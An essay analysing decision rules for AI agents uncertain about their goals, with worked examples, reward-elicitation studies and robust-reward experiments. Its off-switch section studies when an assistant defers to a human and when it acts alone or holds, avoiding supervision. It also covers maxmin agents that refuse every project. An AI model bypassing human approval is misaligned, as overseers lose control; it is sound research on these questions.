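Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, uses a pair of bets like A and B to argue that a perfectly rational agent must have exact probabilities. One bet loses \$10 if some proposition is true and wins \$15 if it is false, and the other does the reverse. The agent knows in advance that it will get both offers, one right after the other. Accepting both guarantees \$5, so refusing both is worse whatever happens. But if the agent's probability for the proposition ranges from 10 to 80 percent, the bets have worst-case average payoffs of −\$5 and −\$7.50, and a maxmin agent that evaluates them one at a time refuses both.

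The agent could plan to accept the second bet whenever it refuses the first. Elga objects that an agent that refused the first bet faces the same choice about the second, with the same consequences, as an agent that was never offered the first. If both care only about money, rationality can't require different choices of them. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that an agent without exact probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, another response to Elga, accepts that refusing both bets is irrational.

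Elga's objection, like the sunk-cost example, has less force against a machine that its designers can hold to a plan. A harder problem arises when the agent must accept or reject all of project A before it knows whether it will be offered B. If B arrives with probability $q$, the plan of accepting A, and then B if it arrives, has an expected value of $2q-(1-q)=3q-1$ under translation 2, the worse of the two translations for this plan. The maxmin agent therefore accepts A if $q$ is above 1/3. If B never arrives, the agent has done a project it would have refused if offered that project alone.

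Planning ahead can remove the band of inaction that Dow and Werlang found. With a limit order, an investor names a price in advance and trades only if the market reaches it. *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2020) shows that investors who trade this way behave exactly as if they had ordinary probabilities, however averse they are to ambiguity.

The same thing can happen in the corridor. When work costs a fee and the opposite job pays the same fee, a maxmin agent that knows the fee and uses the bare translations holds whenever it is between −1 and 3. If the fee is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range and the agent must commit to a plan before learning it, its best plan is to work if the fee is below 1 and do the opposite job if it is above 1. Under translation 1, this plan is worth 3 on average when the fee is low and −1 when it is high, and the reverse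 is true under translation 2. The plan therefore has an expected value of 1 under either translation, and the agent almost never holds.

### When pairing can't help

Much, but not all, of the paralysis under maxmin therefore comes from evaluating acts one at a time. Suppose a third translation counts any interference as harm, so that A and B are each worth −1 under it. Doing both is now worth 2, 2 and −2 under the three translations. The maxmin agent holds, because every combination of A and B has negative value under translation 3. A minimax regret agent that considers the projects together still does 0.75 of each, with a worst-case regret of 1.5.

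Pairing can also fail when every project gains under some translation. If A yields 1 and −3, and B yields −3 and 1, the pair is worth −2 under both translations. A standard result about linear inequalities shows that some mix of the available projects gains under every translation unless some set of weights on the translations gives no project a positive average. No such weights exist for the original A and B, because A's average is zero or less only if translation 1 has a weight of at most 0.25, and B's only if that weight is at least 0.75.

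A good mix may need more than two projects. The essay *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* considers a donor choosing between charities that help poor people, farmed animals and wild animals. Each charity might harm one of the other groups, as when reducing poverty leads people to eat more meat. In the essay's figures, no single charity or pair is sure to benefit all three groups, but giving the charities one, four and five units of money respectively benefits the groups by at least 10, 50 and 50.

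A commenter on the essay points out that if benefits to the three groups can be added, at least one charity must be safe by itself. In the example, the wild animal charity does at least 80 units of good in total. An averaging agent similarly adds up values across translations, so it doesn't need B to justify doing A. According to the essay, no portfolio can make up for breaking a rule if a moral theory allows no compensation. Likewise, if a translation forbids an act outright, nothing else in a plan could make up for including that act.

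### Weights that would justify the choice

If a maxmin agent holds after considering every mix of its projects, there are some weights at which an averaging agent would be content to hold as well. A similar result covers minimax regret. Eysenbach, Tyo and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unknown Reward Functions*, apply a textbook theorem to agents with several candidate reward functions. Let $R_i(f)$ be the loss from act $f$ under translation $i$, which can be either its regret or minus its utility. Suppose $f$ has the lowest average loss for some weights $w$, and this average equals $f$'s largest loss under any translation. Then no act $g$ has a smaller largest loss, because

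$$\max_i R_i(g)\;\ge\;\sum_i w_iR_i(g)\;\ge\;\sum_i w_iR_i(f)\;=\;\max_i R_i(f).$$

Such weights are called *least favourable* because they maximise the lowest average loss the agent can attain. An opponent trying to hurt the agent would pick these weights while the agent picks its act.

In the corridor decision, the least favourable weight on translation 1 for regret is 0.25. The average regret is then $0.25\times3(1-x)+0.75x=0.75$ for every $x$, so full-time work, holding and everything in between are equally good on average. Only $x=0.75$ also has a largest regret of 0.75. An AI that finds the least favourable weights and then picks any act that is best for them could therefore choose holding, which has a largest regret of 3.

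The choice of 0.75 is among the best for some weights, but this is weak support for it because the same is true of every other $x$. The weights also change with the stakes. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, the least favourable weight on translation 1 rises to 0.75, which is why the agent still works at such poor odds. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that someone who follows a worst-case rule always chooses as if maximising expected utility. But if an agent makes its decisions separately, the implied probabilities may differ from one decision to the next even though its evidence about the goal has not changed.

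If the agent considers the good job and the poor job together, every weight from 0.25 to 0.75 is least favourable. Doing only the good job is best at all of them, including equal weights. This illustrates a general result in *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026), that the minimax regret rule it studies is optimal for every least favourable set of weights. A choice that is best across this range is much easier to defend than one that is best at only one weight.

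Least favourable weights don't always exist. *Bayesimax Theory* (2025) gives conditions that guarantee them, based on a minimax theorem by Maurice Sion. Anderson and Zachary cite a simpler set of conditions, under which there are finitely many translations, any mixture of two options is also an option, and losses are convex. They also show what can go wrong without mixing. A planner has three options, with these costs:

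| Option | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| y | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| z | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In each scenario, at least one option loses nothing, so each option's loss is also its regret, and minimax regret picks x. But no weighting of the scenarios gives x the lowest average loss. Its average loss is no higher than z's only if scenarios B and C have a combined weight of at most 1/4, and in that case y's is always lower than x's. If the planner could toss a coin between y and z, the expected losses in the three scenarios would be 2.5, 2.5 and 1, each lower than x's loss in that scenario.

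The same problem can arise with only two translations. *Maximin Safety* gives an example with four acts, worth (1, 9), (3, 6), (2, 7) and (4, 4) under two states. Averaging with equal weights picks the first act, alpha-maxmin with alpha at 0.65 picks the second, minimax regret picks the third and maxmin picks the fourth. The third is the only act that no weights make best on average, because the first beats it when the weight on the first state is below 2/3 and the second beats it when that weight is above 1/2. A designer who can't let the agent mix its options should therefore check whether any weights make the minimax regret choice best on average before relying on it.

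### Which decisions suit which rule

Averaging suits long runs of moderate, reversible decisions that the agent has to make separately, because the results don't depend on how the agent groups them. To use it, the agent's designers need weights they can at least roughly defend.

Maxmin suits decisions that risk irreparable loss, when the agent gives up little by not acting or can act later. The agent should apply maxmin to whole plans and exclude extreme weights on the translations. Otherwise, a single translation that rates every project badly will lead the agent to reject them all.

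Minimax regret works best for a single decision with a fixed menu and a divisible job, when neither kind of error is clearly worse and nobody can defend any weights. It is a bad rule for an agent that receives many poor offers. If each job would gain 1 under translation 1 and lose 100 under translation 2, the agent does about 1 percent of each. After a hundred jobs, it has gained about 1 in total if translation 1 is correct and lost about 99 if translation 2 is.

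Alpha-maxmin works well for all-or-nothing jobs of similar size if the designers can say what odds they would demand. Smooth ambiguity works better when the stakes vary widely and there are many unrelated ambiguities, provided the designers can defend their weights.

Someone who only half trusts the weights can compromise. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* proposes a rule with a setting $\lambda$ that runs from 0, for minimax regret, to 1, for averaging. Averaging gives a lower average regret than minimax regret does, and the rule achieves at least a share $\lambda$ of that reduction. In the corridor decision with equal weights, an agent can achieve half of the reduction by working 87.5% of the time, with a worst-case regret of 0.875 and an average shortfall of 0.125.

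## Learning and asking which translation is right

So far the agent has mostly had to decide with what it knew at the start. But its designers may give hints about what they meant, or the agent may be able to ask them. A decision rule must then also let the agent respond sensibly to evidence about the goal and judge how much it is worth to get more.

### A signal that is right three times in four

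Jessica Taylor, who proposed the low-impact maxmin agent, gives a small example of learning without weights, in which the agent must pick one of three outcomes outright.

| Outcome | Translation 1 | Translation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 |

Before choosing, the AI sees a signal that points to the correct translation with probability 0.75. If it plans to take A when the signal points to translation 1 and B when it points to translation 2, it can expect 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 under either translation, compared with 3 from the compromise. A maxmin agent therefore plans to follow the signal, and it needs only the signal's accuracy under each translation, not prior weights. Minimax regret gives the same plan, because following the signal has a regret of 1.25 and the compromise has a regret of 2.

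Suppose the signal arrives, points to translation 1, and the agent runs its rule again. Both translations are still possible. Outcome A has a worst case of 0 and a largest regret of 5, while the compromise has a worst case of 3 and a largest regret of 2. The maxmin and minimax regret agents therefore both take the compromise. The same happens if the signal points to translation 2, so an agent that always re-runs its rule gets 3, when its own plan would have given it 3.75 under either translation.

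The other rules do this only at some settings:

- Under alpha-maxmin, A scores $5(1-\alpha)$ after the signal, so the agent switches to the compromise if alpha exceeds 0.4. Below 0.4 it prefers A to the compromise, but it likes B exactly as much, so the signal is no help to it.
- Under smooth ambiguity with equal weights at the start, the signal raises translation 1's weight to 0.75. With exponential $\phi$, the agent switches if $0.75e^{-5\theta}+0.25$ exceeds $e^{-3\theta}$, which happens when $\theta$ is above about 0.27.
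- Under averaging with equal weights, A is worth 3.75 after the signal and the compromise is worth 3, so the agent never switches.

A set of weights helps a maxmin agent only if it is fairly narrow. Suppose the weight on translation 1 ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. After a signal for translation 1, Bayes' rule changes the range to 0.56 to 0.875. A's worst average is then 2.81, and the agent still compromises. The agent keeps to its plan if the original range lies strictly between 1/3 and 2/3.

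Taylor sees a tension between learning of this kind and the low-impact agent's safety guarantee. The guarantee requires the agent to start with everything its designers know. If that knowledge already explains a later signal, the agent can't learn anything more about its goal from that signal. Taylor had no way to avoid this problem while keeping the guarantee.

### Why the plan falls apart

Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*, meaning that the agent's later preferences contradict the plan it judged best at the start. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, describe two principles that together rule it out. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to choose, after receiving some news, what it would have chosen in advance for that case. Consequentialism requires the agent to ignore what would have happened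 had the news been different.

In Taylor's example, the plan is safe under translation 2 because, when that translation is correct, the signal usually points to it and the agent takes B. Once the signal has pointed to translation 1, those cases can no longer happen. A consequentialist agent therefore stops counting them, and A looks risky with no good cases to offset the risk.

Larry Epstein and Michel Le Breton proved in 1993 that, under minimal assumptions, only an expected utility maximiser can avoid such reversals altogether. Savochkin and colleagues quote Marciano Siniscalchi's summary that a modeller can "pick any two out of three ingredients": full generality in attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism and dynamic consistency.

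### Committing to the plan

The simplest remedy is to give up consequentialism and have the agent choose one policy that covers every possible signal, then carry it out without reconsidering. The updating rule for infrafunctions does this by still counting the outcomes under the signal that didn't arrive. After a signal for translation 1, the agent compares A with the compromise, assuming in both cases that it would have taken B after the opposite signal. A then scores 3.75 under both translations. The compromise scores 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 under translation 1 and 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.5 under translation 2. Its worst case of 2.25 is lower than A's 3.75, so the agent takes A.

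Commitment works well for signals the designers can list in advance. It helps less with a remark or correction that nobody foresaw, because the plan doesn't cover it. In Taylor's example, a sophisticated agent that can't commit would foresee that it will compromise whatever signal it receives, so it would treat the signal as worthless.

Minimax regret has a second source of inconsistency because its menu shrinks as options expire. A milder form of memory is enough to fix this. In *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015), the agent keeps forgone opportunities in the menu when it calculates regret, so it never reverses its plan if it learns nothing new. In the corridor example, where the overhaul was available only today, an agent that still measures regret against the overhaul tomorrow will hold as planned instead of switching to work, though holding was hard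 to defend in the first place.

Remembering old options isn't enough when an agent gets new information. In Taylor's example, the agent changes its mind after the signal even though all three outcomes are still available.

### Rectangular sets of priors

A maxmin agent can keep both principles if its set of distributions is *rectangular*, the term used in Epstein and Schneider's *Recursive multiple-priors* (2003). Such a set freely combines views about the news with views about what follows from it, as Bastianello and colleagues' enlarged set does. For a signal with two possible values, it has the form

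$$\{\,a\,p_1+(1-a)\,p_2 \;:\; a\in[\underline{a},\overline{a}],\; p_1\in C_1,\; p_2\in C_2\,\},$$

where $a$ is the probability that the signal points to translation 1, $C_1$ is the set of beliefs the agent might hold if it does, and $C_2$ is the set it might hold if it doesn't. Epstein and Schneider prove that an agent that satisfies the maxmin axioms at every stage is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. Any set that isn't rectangular has a smallest rectangular set around it.

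In Taylor's example, the set of weights from 0.3 to 0.7 isn't rectangular. A signal for either translation can leave that translation with a weight as low as 0.56, but this requires a starting weight of 0.3 for translation 1 and 0.7 for translation 2. The enlarged set allows both low weights at once, as if the signal were right only 56 percent of the time. Following the signal is then worth 2.81 at worst, and the agent plans to compromise from the start. The result is more extreme for the bare translations, because the enlarged set includes the possibility that the signal is always wrong.

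So the agent becomes consistent by giving up the better plan and ignoring its knowledge that the signal is right 75 percent of the time. Epstein and Schneider find the same drawback with Ellsberg's urn. They conclude that consistency is problematic there but natural in many other settings, such as models of asset prices, where people form beliefs one step at a time. An agent learning its goal from a source of known reliability seems closer to the urn case.

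Rectangularity also depends on what the agent will learn and when. A set that is rectangular for one sequence of answers may not be rectangular for another, which is a problem for an agent that chooses its own questions. Halpern and Leung point out that models of this kind fix in advance what the agent will learn and when, regardless of what it does.

The smooth model is even more restrictive. Savochkin and colleagues studied news with two possible values and proved that a smooth agent can satisfy both principles in only three cases. In the first two, either the news or what follows it is unambiguous. The third requires that $\phi$ be exponential and that the agent's ranking of acts after the news would be the same whatever probability the news had. Taylor's signal fails the second requirement. An agent that knew the signal for translation 1 had probability 0.75 would know that translation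 1 was correct and would prefer A, but if it knew the probability was 0.25, it would prefer B.

### Weighting translations by how well they predicted the evidence

Neither remedy above solves a more basic problem. An agent with only bare translations learns nothing from an imperfect signal. However many signals point to translation 1, translation 2 remains possible and its worst case still counts in full.

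*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) illustrates this with a bakery robot that falls down the stairs while carrying 1,000 cupcakes. The robot knows that the fall broke either one cupcake or ten. Carrying on earns 10,000 if one is broken and loses 10,000 if ten are, going back earns nothing, and opening the box to check costs 4,999. A passer-by then reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This makes ten breakages less likely, but an agent that updates each hypothesis separately can't take that into account. Its first hypothesis still implies one broken cupcake and its second still implies ten, and this would be true even if the passer-by had reported 990 intact.

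Their solution attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each hypothesis. These numbers start at 1 if nothing favours either hypothesis. After some evidence, the agent multiplies each one by the probability that its hypothesis gave to the evidence, then rescales them so that the largest is 1. It chooses the act that minimises the largest *weighted* expected regret:

$$\min_f\,\max_i\;\alpha_i\,R_i(f),$$

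where $\alpha_i$ is the number for hypothesis $i$ and $R_i(f)$ is the expected regret of act $f$ under it. Without the passer-by, the robot checks, for a regret of 4,999. The report lowers the number for ten breakages to about 0.39, which cuts the weighted regret of carrying on from 10,000 to about 3,850, so the robot carries on without checking.

When Taylor's agent receives a signal for translation 1, the weight on that translation stays at 1 and the weight on translation 2 falls to 0.25/0.75, or one third. The weighted regret is now 5/3 for A and 2 for the compromise, so the agent takes A, as planned. A second signal for translation 1 would lower the weight on translation 2 to one ninth. As signals accumulate, the agent comes to behave like one that maximises expected utility under the correct translation.

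This fixes the example, but not every similar case. If the signal were right only 65 percent of the time, following it would have a regret of 1.75 and would still be the better plan. But after the signal, translation 2 would have a weight of 0.54 and A would have a weighted regret of 2.69, so the agent would compromise instead of following the signal. Halpern and Leung acknowledge that their rule can be dynamically inconsistent and leave open how a regret-minimising agent should plan around its later choices.

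They also stress that the updating is appropriate only if a stable process generates the evidence, which rules out hints from designers whose own intentions are shifting. Still, for an agent with no prior weights, this kind of updating seems the most useful of the remedies because it lets evidence count gradually. A cruder alternative, which Halpern and Leung attribute to Epstein and Schneider, discards any hypothesis whose relative likelihood falls below a threshold, and someone would have to justify the choice of threshold. At 0.2, Taylor's agent would keep translation 2 after one adverse signal and drop it after two.

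### What an answer is worth

The bakery robot could buy certainty for 4,999. Suppose the agent in the corridor decision can give up $k$ units of something both translations value equally to learn which translation is correct. It then works full time if the answer is translation 1 and holds if it is translation 2, so asking yields $3-k$ under translation 1 and $-k$ under translation 2. The most an agent will give up is the $k$ at which the value of asking equals that of its best choice without asking.

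Averaging with equal weights gives $1.5-k$ for asking and 1 for working full time, so the agent asks as long as $k$ is no more than 0.5. Without asking, it would work full time, so the answer is useful only because it may save the agent from losing 1.

A maxmin agent with the bare translations would give up nothing to ask, because holding guarantees 0 and asking has a worst case of $-k$. In Taylor's example, however, the same agent would give up as much as 2 for a certain answer, because the answer would raise its worst case from 3 to 5.

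With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, asking has a worst average of 0.9 − $k$ in the corridor, and full-time work has a worst average of 0.2. The agent will therefore give up as much as 0.7 to ask, more than the averaging agent would.

Under minimax regret, asking has a regret of $k$ whichever translation is correct. If the agent can divide the job or randomise, its lowest maximum regret without asking is 0.75, so it asks when $k$ is at most 0.75. If it can do neither, that regret rises to 1, and it asks when $k$ is at most 1.

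Under alpha-maxmin, asking scores $3(1-\alpha)-k$, full-time work scores $3-4\alpha$, and holding scores 0. The agent is willing to ask if $k$ is no more than the smaller of $\alpha$ and $3(1-\alpha)$. The limit is $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is below 0.75 and $3(1-\alpha)$ when it is above. The agent accepts the largest $k$ when it is nearly undecided between working and holding.

For the exponential smooth agent with $\theta=1$ and equal weights, we can compare sure utilities. Working 27 percent of the time is as good as a sure 0.13, and a free answer is as good as

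$$-\ln\left(\tfrac12 e^{-3}+\tfrac12\right)\approx 0.64,$$

so the agent pays up to about 0.51.

If the job can be divided, no sensible rule would have an agent give up more than 0.75 to learn which translation is right. Working three quarters of the time yields 2.25 under translation 1 and −0.75 under translation 2, and an agent that gives up more than 0.75 does worse than that under both. The most an agent using minimax regret would give up is exactly 0.75.

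The next table adds a case in which the gain is 1,000 and the loss is still 1.

| Rule | Most it pays, gain 3 | Most it pays, gain 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Maxmin, bare translations | 0 | 0 |
| Maxmin, weights 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Maxmin, weights 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Alpha-maxmin, alpha 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Alpha-maxmin, alpha 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
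| Smooth ambiguity, theta 1 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The smooth agent's odd figure in the last column comes from exponential $\phi$, which is almost flat at high utilities. At a gain of 1,000, the agent works less than 1 percent of the time. An answer could raise its utility under translation 1 from about 7 to 1,000, but the increase barely affects its score. Designers who want an agent to ask when the stakes are large should be wary of exponential $\phi$.

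The rules differ further when answers are imperfect. If the answer is right only 75 percent of the time, it has no value in the corridor to an averaging agent with equal weights. After an answer favouring translation 2, the agent's weight on translation 1 is exactly 0.25, where working and holding are equally good, so it never has a reason to stop working. A minimax regret agent could plan to work full time after an answer favouring translation 1 and a third of the time after an answer favouring translation 2. That would reduce its largest regret from 0.75 to 0.5, so the answer is worth up to 0.25 to it. But the agent has to keep to the plan, because if it re-runs the bare rule after the answer, it will work 0.75 of the time whatever the answer is and gain nothing from having asked.

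### Choosing which question to ask

A real goal may have hundreds of uncertain values, and an agent can't ask about them all. It also can't learn them by acting, as Manski's planner did by enrolling pupils. Regan and Boutilier's *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) uses minimax regret to choose the questions. The agent knows how its actions change the world, but it knows only upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state. It can ask the user whether a particular reward is at least some amount $b$, and it sets $b$ halfway between the bounds, so either answer halves the gap. For the middle cell of the corridor, which is worth −1 or 3, it would ask whether the value is at least 1, and the answer would determine which value is correct.

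The study compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. One picks the reward with the widest gap. The other first finds the minimax regret policy and the rival policy that would make the agent regret it most. It then multiplies each gap by how often either policy would collect that reward, and asks about the reward with the largest product. A wide gap in a state that neither policy visits therefore gets no weight.

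On 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, the second method reduced the largest possible regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. The agent then had a provably optimal policy, yet 67.8 percent of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. Asking about the widest gaps left only 15.6 percent but reduced regret more slowly. The regret-guided agent asked no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and used the rest to prove it.

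Regan and Boutilier also tested a task with 900 state-action pairs, in which an agent divides computing resources between two servers as demand changes. Regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions. The agent guided by regret queried 12 percent of the rewards on average, while one guided by maxmin queried 68 percent. In the random problems, questions guided by regret even led to better worst-case values than questions guided by maxmin, except at the very start.

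The design suggests why. The maxmin version weighted each gap by how often its own cautious policy would collect the reward, and ignored rival policies. In the corridor, such an agent would stay at one end and have no reason to ask about the middle cell, the only one in dispute. A regret-minimising agent asks about rewards it might be missing as well as those it plans to collect.

These results come from simulated users who always answered correctly. Exact calculation of minimax regret was feasible only for small problems, though an approximation kept the average error well under 10 percent. Later work extended the approach to safety. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider an agent that may change only features of its surroundings that the user has explicitly permitted, and they use minimax regret to decide which permissions it should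 request. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, they look for the fewest questions that will either find a safe policy or prove that none exists.

Other recent methods aim to learn the utility function itself. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot asks a person to compare two possible courses of action, choosing the pair for which the answer should reveal the most about the reward. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) needed about 40 comparisons per person to learn how people weigh the goals of heart transplant allocation, such as survival after surgery and deaths on the waiting list. They then optimised a policy for the combined answers. It achieved 95 percent of the value possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66 percent for the current US policy.

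Zilberstein and colleagues elicit preferences over hypothetical results, including ones that no current policy could produce, so that the answers will still apply if the feasible policies change. Regan and Boutilier's agent asks fewer questions and leaves two thirds of its uncertainty in place. It learns enough for one problem, but may have to start asking again when its world model changes. Learning everything, though, is feasible only if the goal has a simple form. Zilberstein and colleagues assume that utility is a weighted sum of the separate goals. They prove that if utility can take any form that increases with each goal, even finding the best result for two people can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of goals.

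### When to let a human decide

An agent can propose an act and let a human approve it or switch the agent off, instead of asking a question and then acting. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon analysed this choice in 2025, building on an earlier model, the off-switch game. Their assistant has learned something about a human's utility from her past choices. It can carry out a new act at once, keep the status quo, or defer to her. She may make mistakes, and makes more when the new act and the status quo are close in value to her.

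Benavoli and colleagues prove results for four cases:

| | Human never errs | Human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is uncertain of her utility | Deferring is always optimal | Deferring is optimal if uncertainty is large enough relative to her errors |
| Assistant is certain of her utility | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never optimal |

In the corridor, suppose the human picks the wrong option with probability $e$ under either translation. If an averaging agent has weight $w$ on translation 1, deferring is worth $3w(1-e)-(1-w)e$. With equal weights this is $1.5-2e$, which beats the 1 from full-time work if she errs less than a quarter of the time. With a weight of 0.9, the agent defers only if she errs less than about 3.6 percent of the time. With a weight of 1, any chance of error makes it act alone.

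If an assistant is penalised for contacting the human and has no uncertainty, it never defers, even to a human who makes no mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a human who wants to stay in charge shouldn't impose such a penalty. In their 1,000 simulations, the assistant learned from 30 noisy choices and never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility. They take this as an argument against building assistants on models that give point predictions with no measure of uncertainty.

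The argument assumes that the assistant averages, and it changes under a different rule. A maxmin agent with the bare translations won't defer to a human who might err, because her mistakes could leave it worse off under translation 2, so it holds instead. Holding is a less worrying way to avoid supervision than acting alone, but the human doesn't get the help she wanted.

An assistant can also go wrong by treating every inconsistent answer as a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues show that a human with several conflicting standards, forced to choose between options she can't compare, may choose differently from one day to the next, and the assistant will conclude that she is making errors. They recommend letting her answer that neither option is better. Designers who never imagined a fifth cell may well be in her position, and an agent that forces them to choose could end up trusting their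 judgement less because they had no settled view to report.

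## Experiments with agents unsure of their reward

When nobody can answer its questions, an agent has to act on the candidate translations of its goal that it has. Researchers have compared some of the decision rules on agents in roughly this position, though none of the experiments translates a goal from one world model to another. In some, the agent has many candidate reward functions for a single task, each of which assigns points to what the agent does. In others, the agent knows the reward but not the environment, or has several goals at once.

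### Terrain the designer never saw

In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward that works well on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot then has to cross maps where 5 percent of the cells are lava, which she never considered.

The robot treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted. A candidate reward is plausible if the behaviour the written reward produces on her own maps also scores well under the candidate. Those maps had no lava, so candidates that punish lava fit as well as candidates that ignore it. The robot samples a set of candidates and picks the route whose lowest score across them is highest. It avoids lava far more reliably than a robot that takes the written reward literally.

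The experiment doesn't show that maxmin beats averaging, because the literal robot has only one candidate reward. A robot that averaged over the same candidates as the maxmin robot might have avoided some of the lava, but this wasn't tested. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that their robot would avoid a pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

The worst-case planner needed a zero point for each candidate reward, just as a maxmin agent needs one for each translation of its goal. The study compared three: the starting state, the average behaviour on the designer's maps, and the rewards available on other routes. Using the starting state resembles Taylor's status quo convention and makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. Average behaviour on the designer's maps worked best, probably because the new maps were similar to the old ones. An agent with a record of approved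 behaviour may therefore have a better baseline than doing nothing.

The planner could also take the worst case once for a whole route or separately at every step. Taking it at every step removes the benefit of any hedge, such as the one between the two mirrored jobs, but it was substantially more robust in the experiment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because they had only a sample of candidates. Protecting a whole route requires a single sampled candidate that penalizes every dangerous kind of cell, whereas separate minimums can use a different candidate for each kind. An agent with an incomplete list of translations might have the same reason to judge steps separately, but it would reject more of the plans that hedge.

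### Between the average and the tail

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, do compare averaging with a worst-case rule over the same candidates. Their agent scores a policy $\pi$ by

$$\lambda\,E[\psi(\pi,R)]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)],$$

where $\psi(\pi,R)$ is how well the policy does under candidate reward $R$. The second term, conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of the candidates. The agent averages when $\lambda$ is 1 and considers only the tail when $\lambda$ is 0.

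In the corridor with equal weights, any tail of half or less contains only translation 2. The score is then $(2\lambda-1)x$, so the agent works full time if $\lambda$ is above 0.5. This is the same as $\varepsilon$-contamination with $\varepsilon=1-\lambda$.

In the first task, a factory must decide whether to repair its machines at each of four stages of wear. Leaving a machine alone is cheaper on average but may be very expensive once the machine is old. The agent has 2,000 candidate cost functions, and the tail is the worst 1 percent. With $\lambda=1$ it never repairs. With $\lambda=0$ it sometimes repairs at the second and third stages and always at the fourth. Intermediate values of $\lambda$ slightly reduce expected reward but greatly improve results in the tail, so even a small weight on bad candidates can be worthwhile when the costs have a long tail.

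In the second task, the agent sees someone cross a grid of white and red cells, walking only on white. It infers that red is probably worse but not how much worse, and from some cells the shortest way out crosses red. The agent took a shortcut through red when it considered only the tail of its own total reward, but avoided red entirely when it considered the tail of its reward minus the demonstrator's.

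For example, suppose a shortcut crosses one red cell and a detour crosses four white ones, and the demonstrator takes the detour.

| Route | Candidate 1: white costs 1, red costs 6 | Candidate 2: white costs 2, red costs 3 | Worst total | Worst result relative to the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −6 | −3 | −6 | −2 |
| Detour | −4 | −8 | −8 | 0 |

Maxmin picks the shortcut when applied to total reward, but the detour when applied to reward relative to the demonstrator's. Savage's minimax regret rule also picks the shortcut, whose largest regret is 2, compared with 5 for the detour. Measuring performance against a demonstrator is therefore closer to setting a status quo at zero than to minimising regret, even though Brown and colleagues call it baseline regret.

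Their method did better, both on average and in the tail, than an older maxmin method and a risk-neutral one. Both rivals also try to match how often the demonstrator visited each kind of cell, however, so the decision rule isn't the only difference. (*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the same blend to continuous tasks whose dynamics are unknown.)

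### The worst k of N

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, use sampling to adjust how cautious an agent is. The agent repeatedly draws $N$ candidate rewards at random and improves its policy against the average of the $k$ worst. If $k$ equals $N$, it averages over all the rewards drawn, and if $k$ is 1 and $N$ is large, it comes close to maxmin.

Suppose an agent in the corridor has weight $w$ on translation 1 and uses the worst 1 of $N$ draws. All $N$ draws are translation 1 with probability $w^N$, so the agent works only if $w^N$ exceeds 1/4. With equal weights, it is indifferent at $N=2$. At $N=20$, it works only if $w$ exceeds about 0.93.

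In the main experiment, the agent looks at an image and picks one of eleven actions. Ten of them each name a digit and earn 1 if the digit is right and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which stands for asking for help, always earns 0.25. The agent's candidates are 2,000 neural networks, which it trains on 60,000 images of digits to predict these rewards. It then sees images of clothes and letters.

An agent that used the worst 1 of 20 on each image separately asked for help with 89 percent of the clothes and 68 percent of the letters. An agent that used a single network, which is the usual approach, asked for help with about 2 percent of the clothes and 1 percent of the letters. The letters that the cautious agent didn't ask about were mostly ones that look like digits, such as o and s.

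Caution lowered the average reward on familiar digits only slightly, from about 0.994 for an agent that averaged over ten networks to 0.976 for the 1-of-20 agent. The averaging agent named 99.4 percent of the digits correctly and almost never asked for help, while the 1-of-20 agent named 96.9 percent correctly and asked for help with 2.8 percent. The study has no comparable figure for the clothes, because a shoe has no correct digit and the study assigned no rewards to new images. It could measure how often the agent asked for help with them, but not the value of doing so.

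Grouping decisions mattered as much here as for the lava robot. When the agent chose its policy for all the clothes together, help requests fell from 89 percent to 29 percent. It was then using the networks that were most pessimistic on average over the whole set, and a network that is pessimistic about one image may be optimistic about another. Designers who test an agent on single decisions could therefore badly misjudge how cautious it will be when it plans for many at once.

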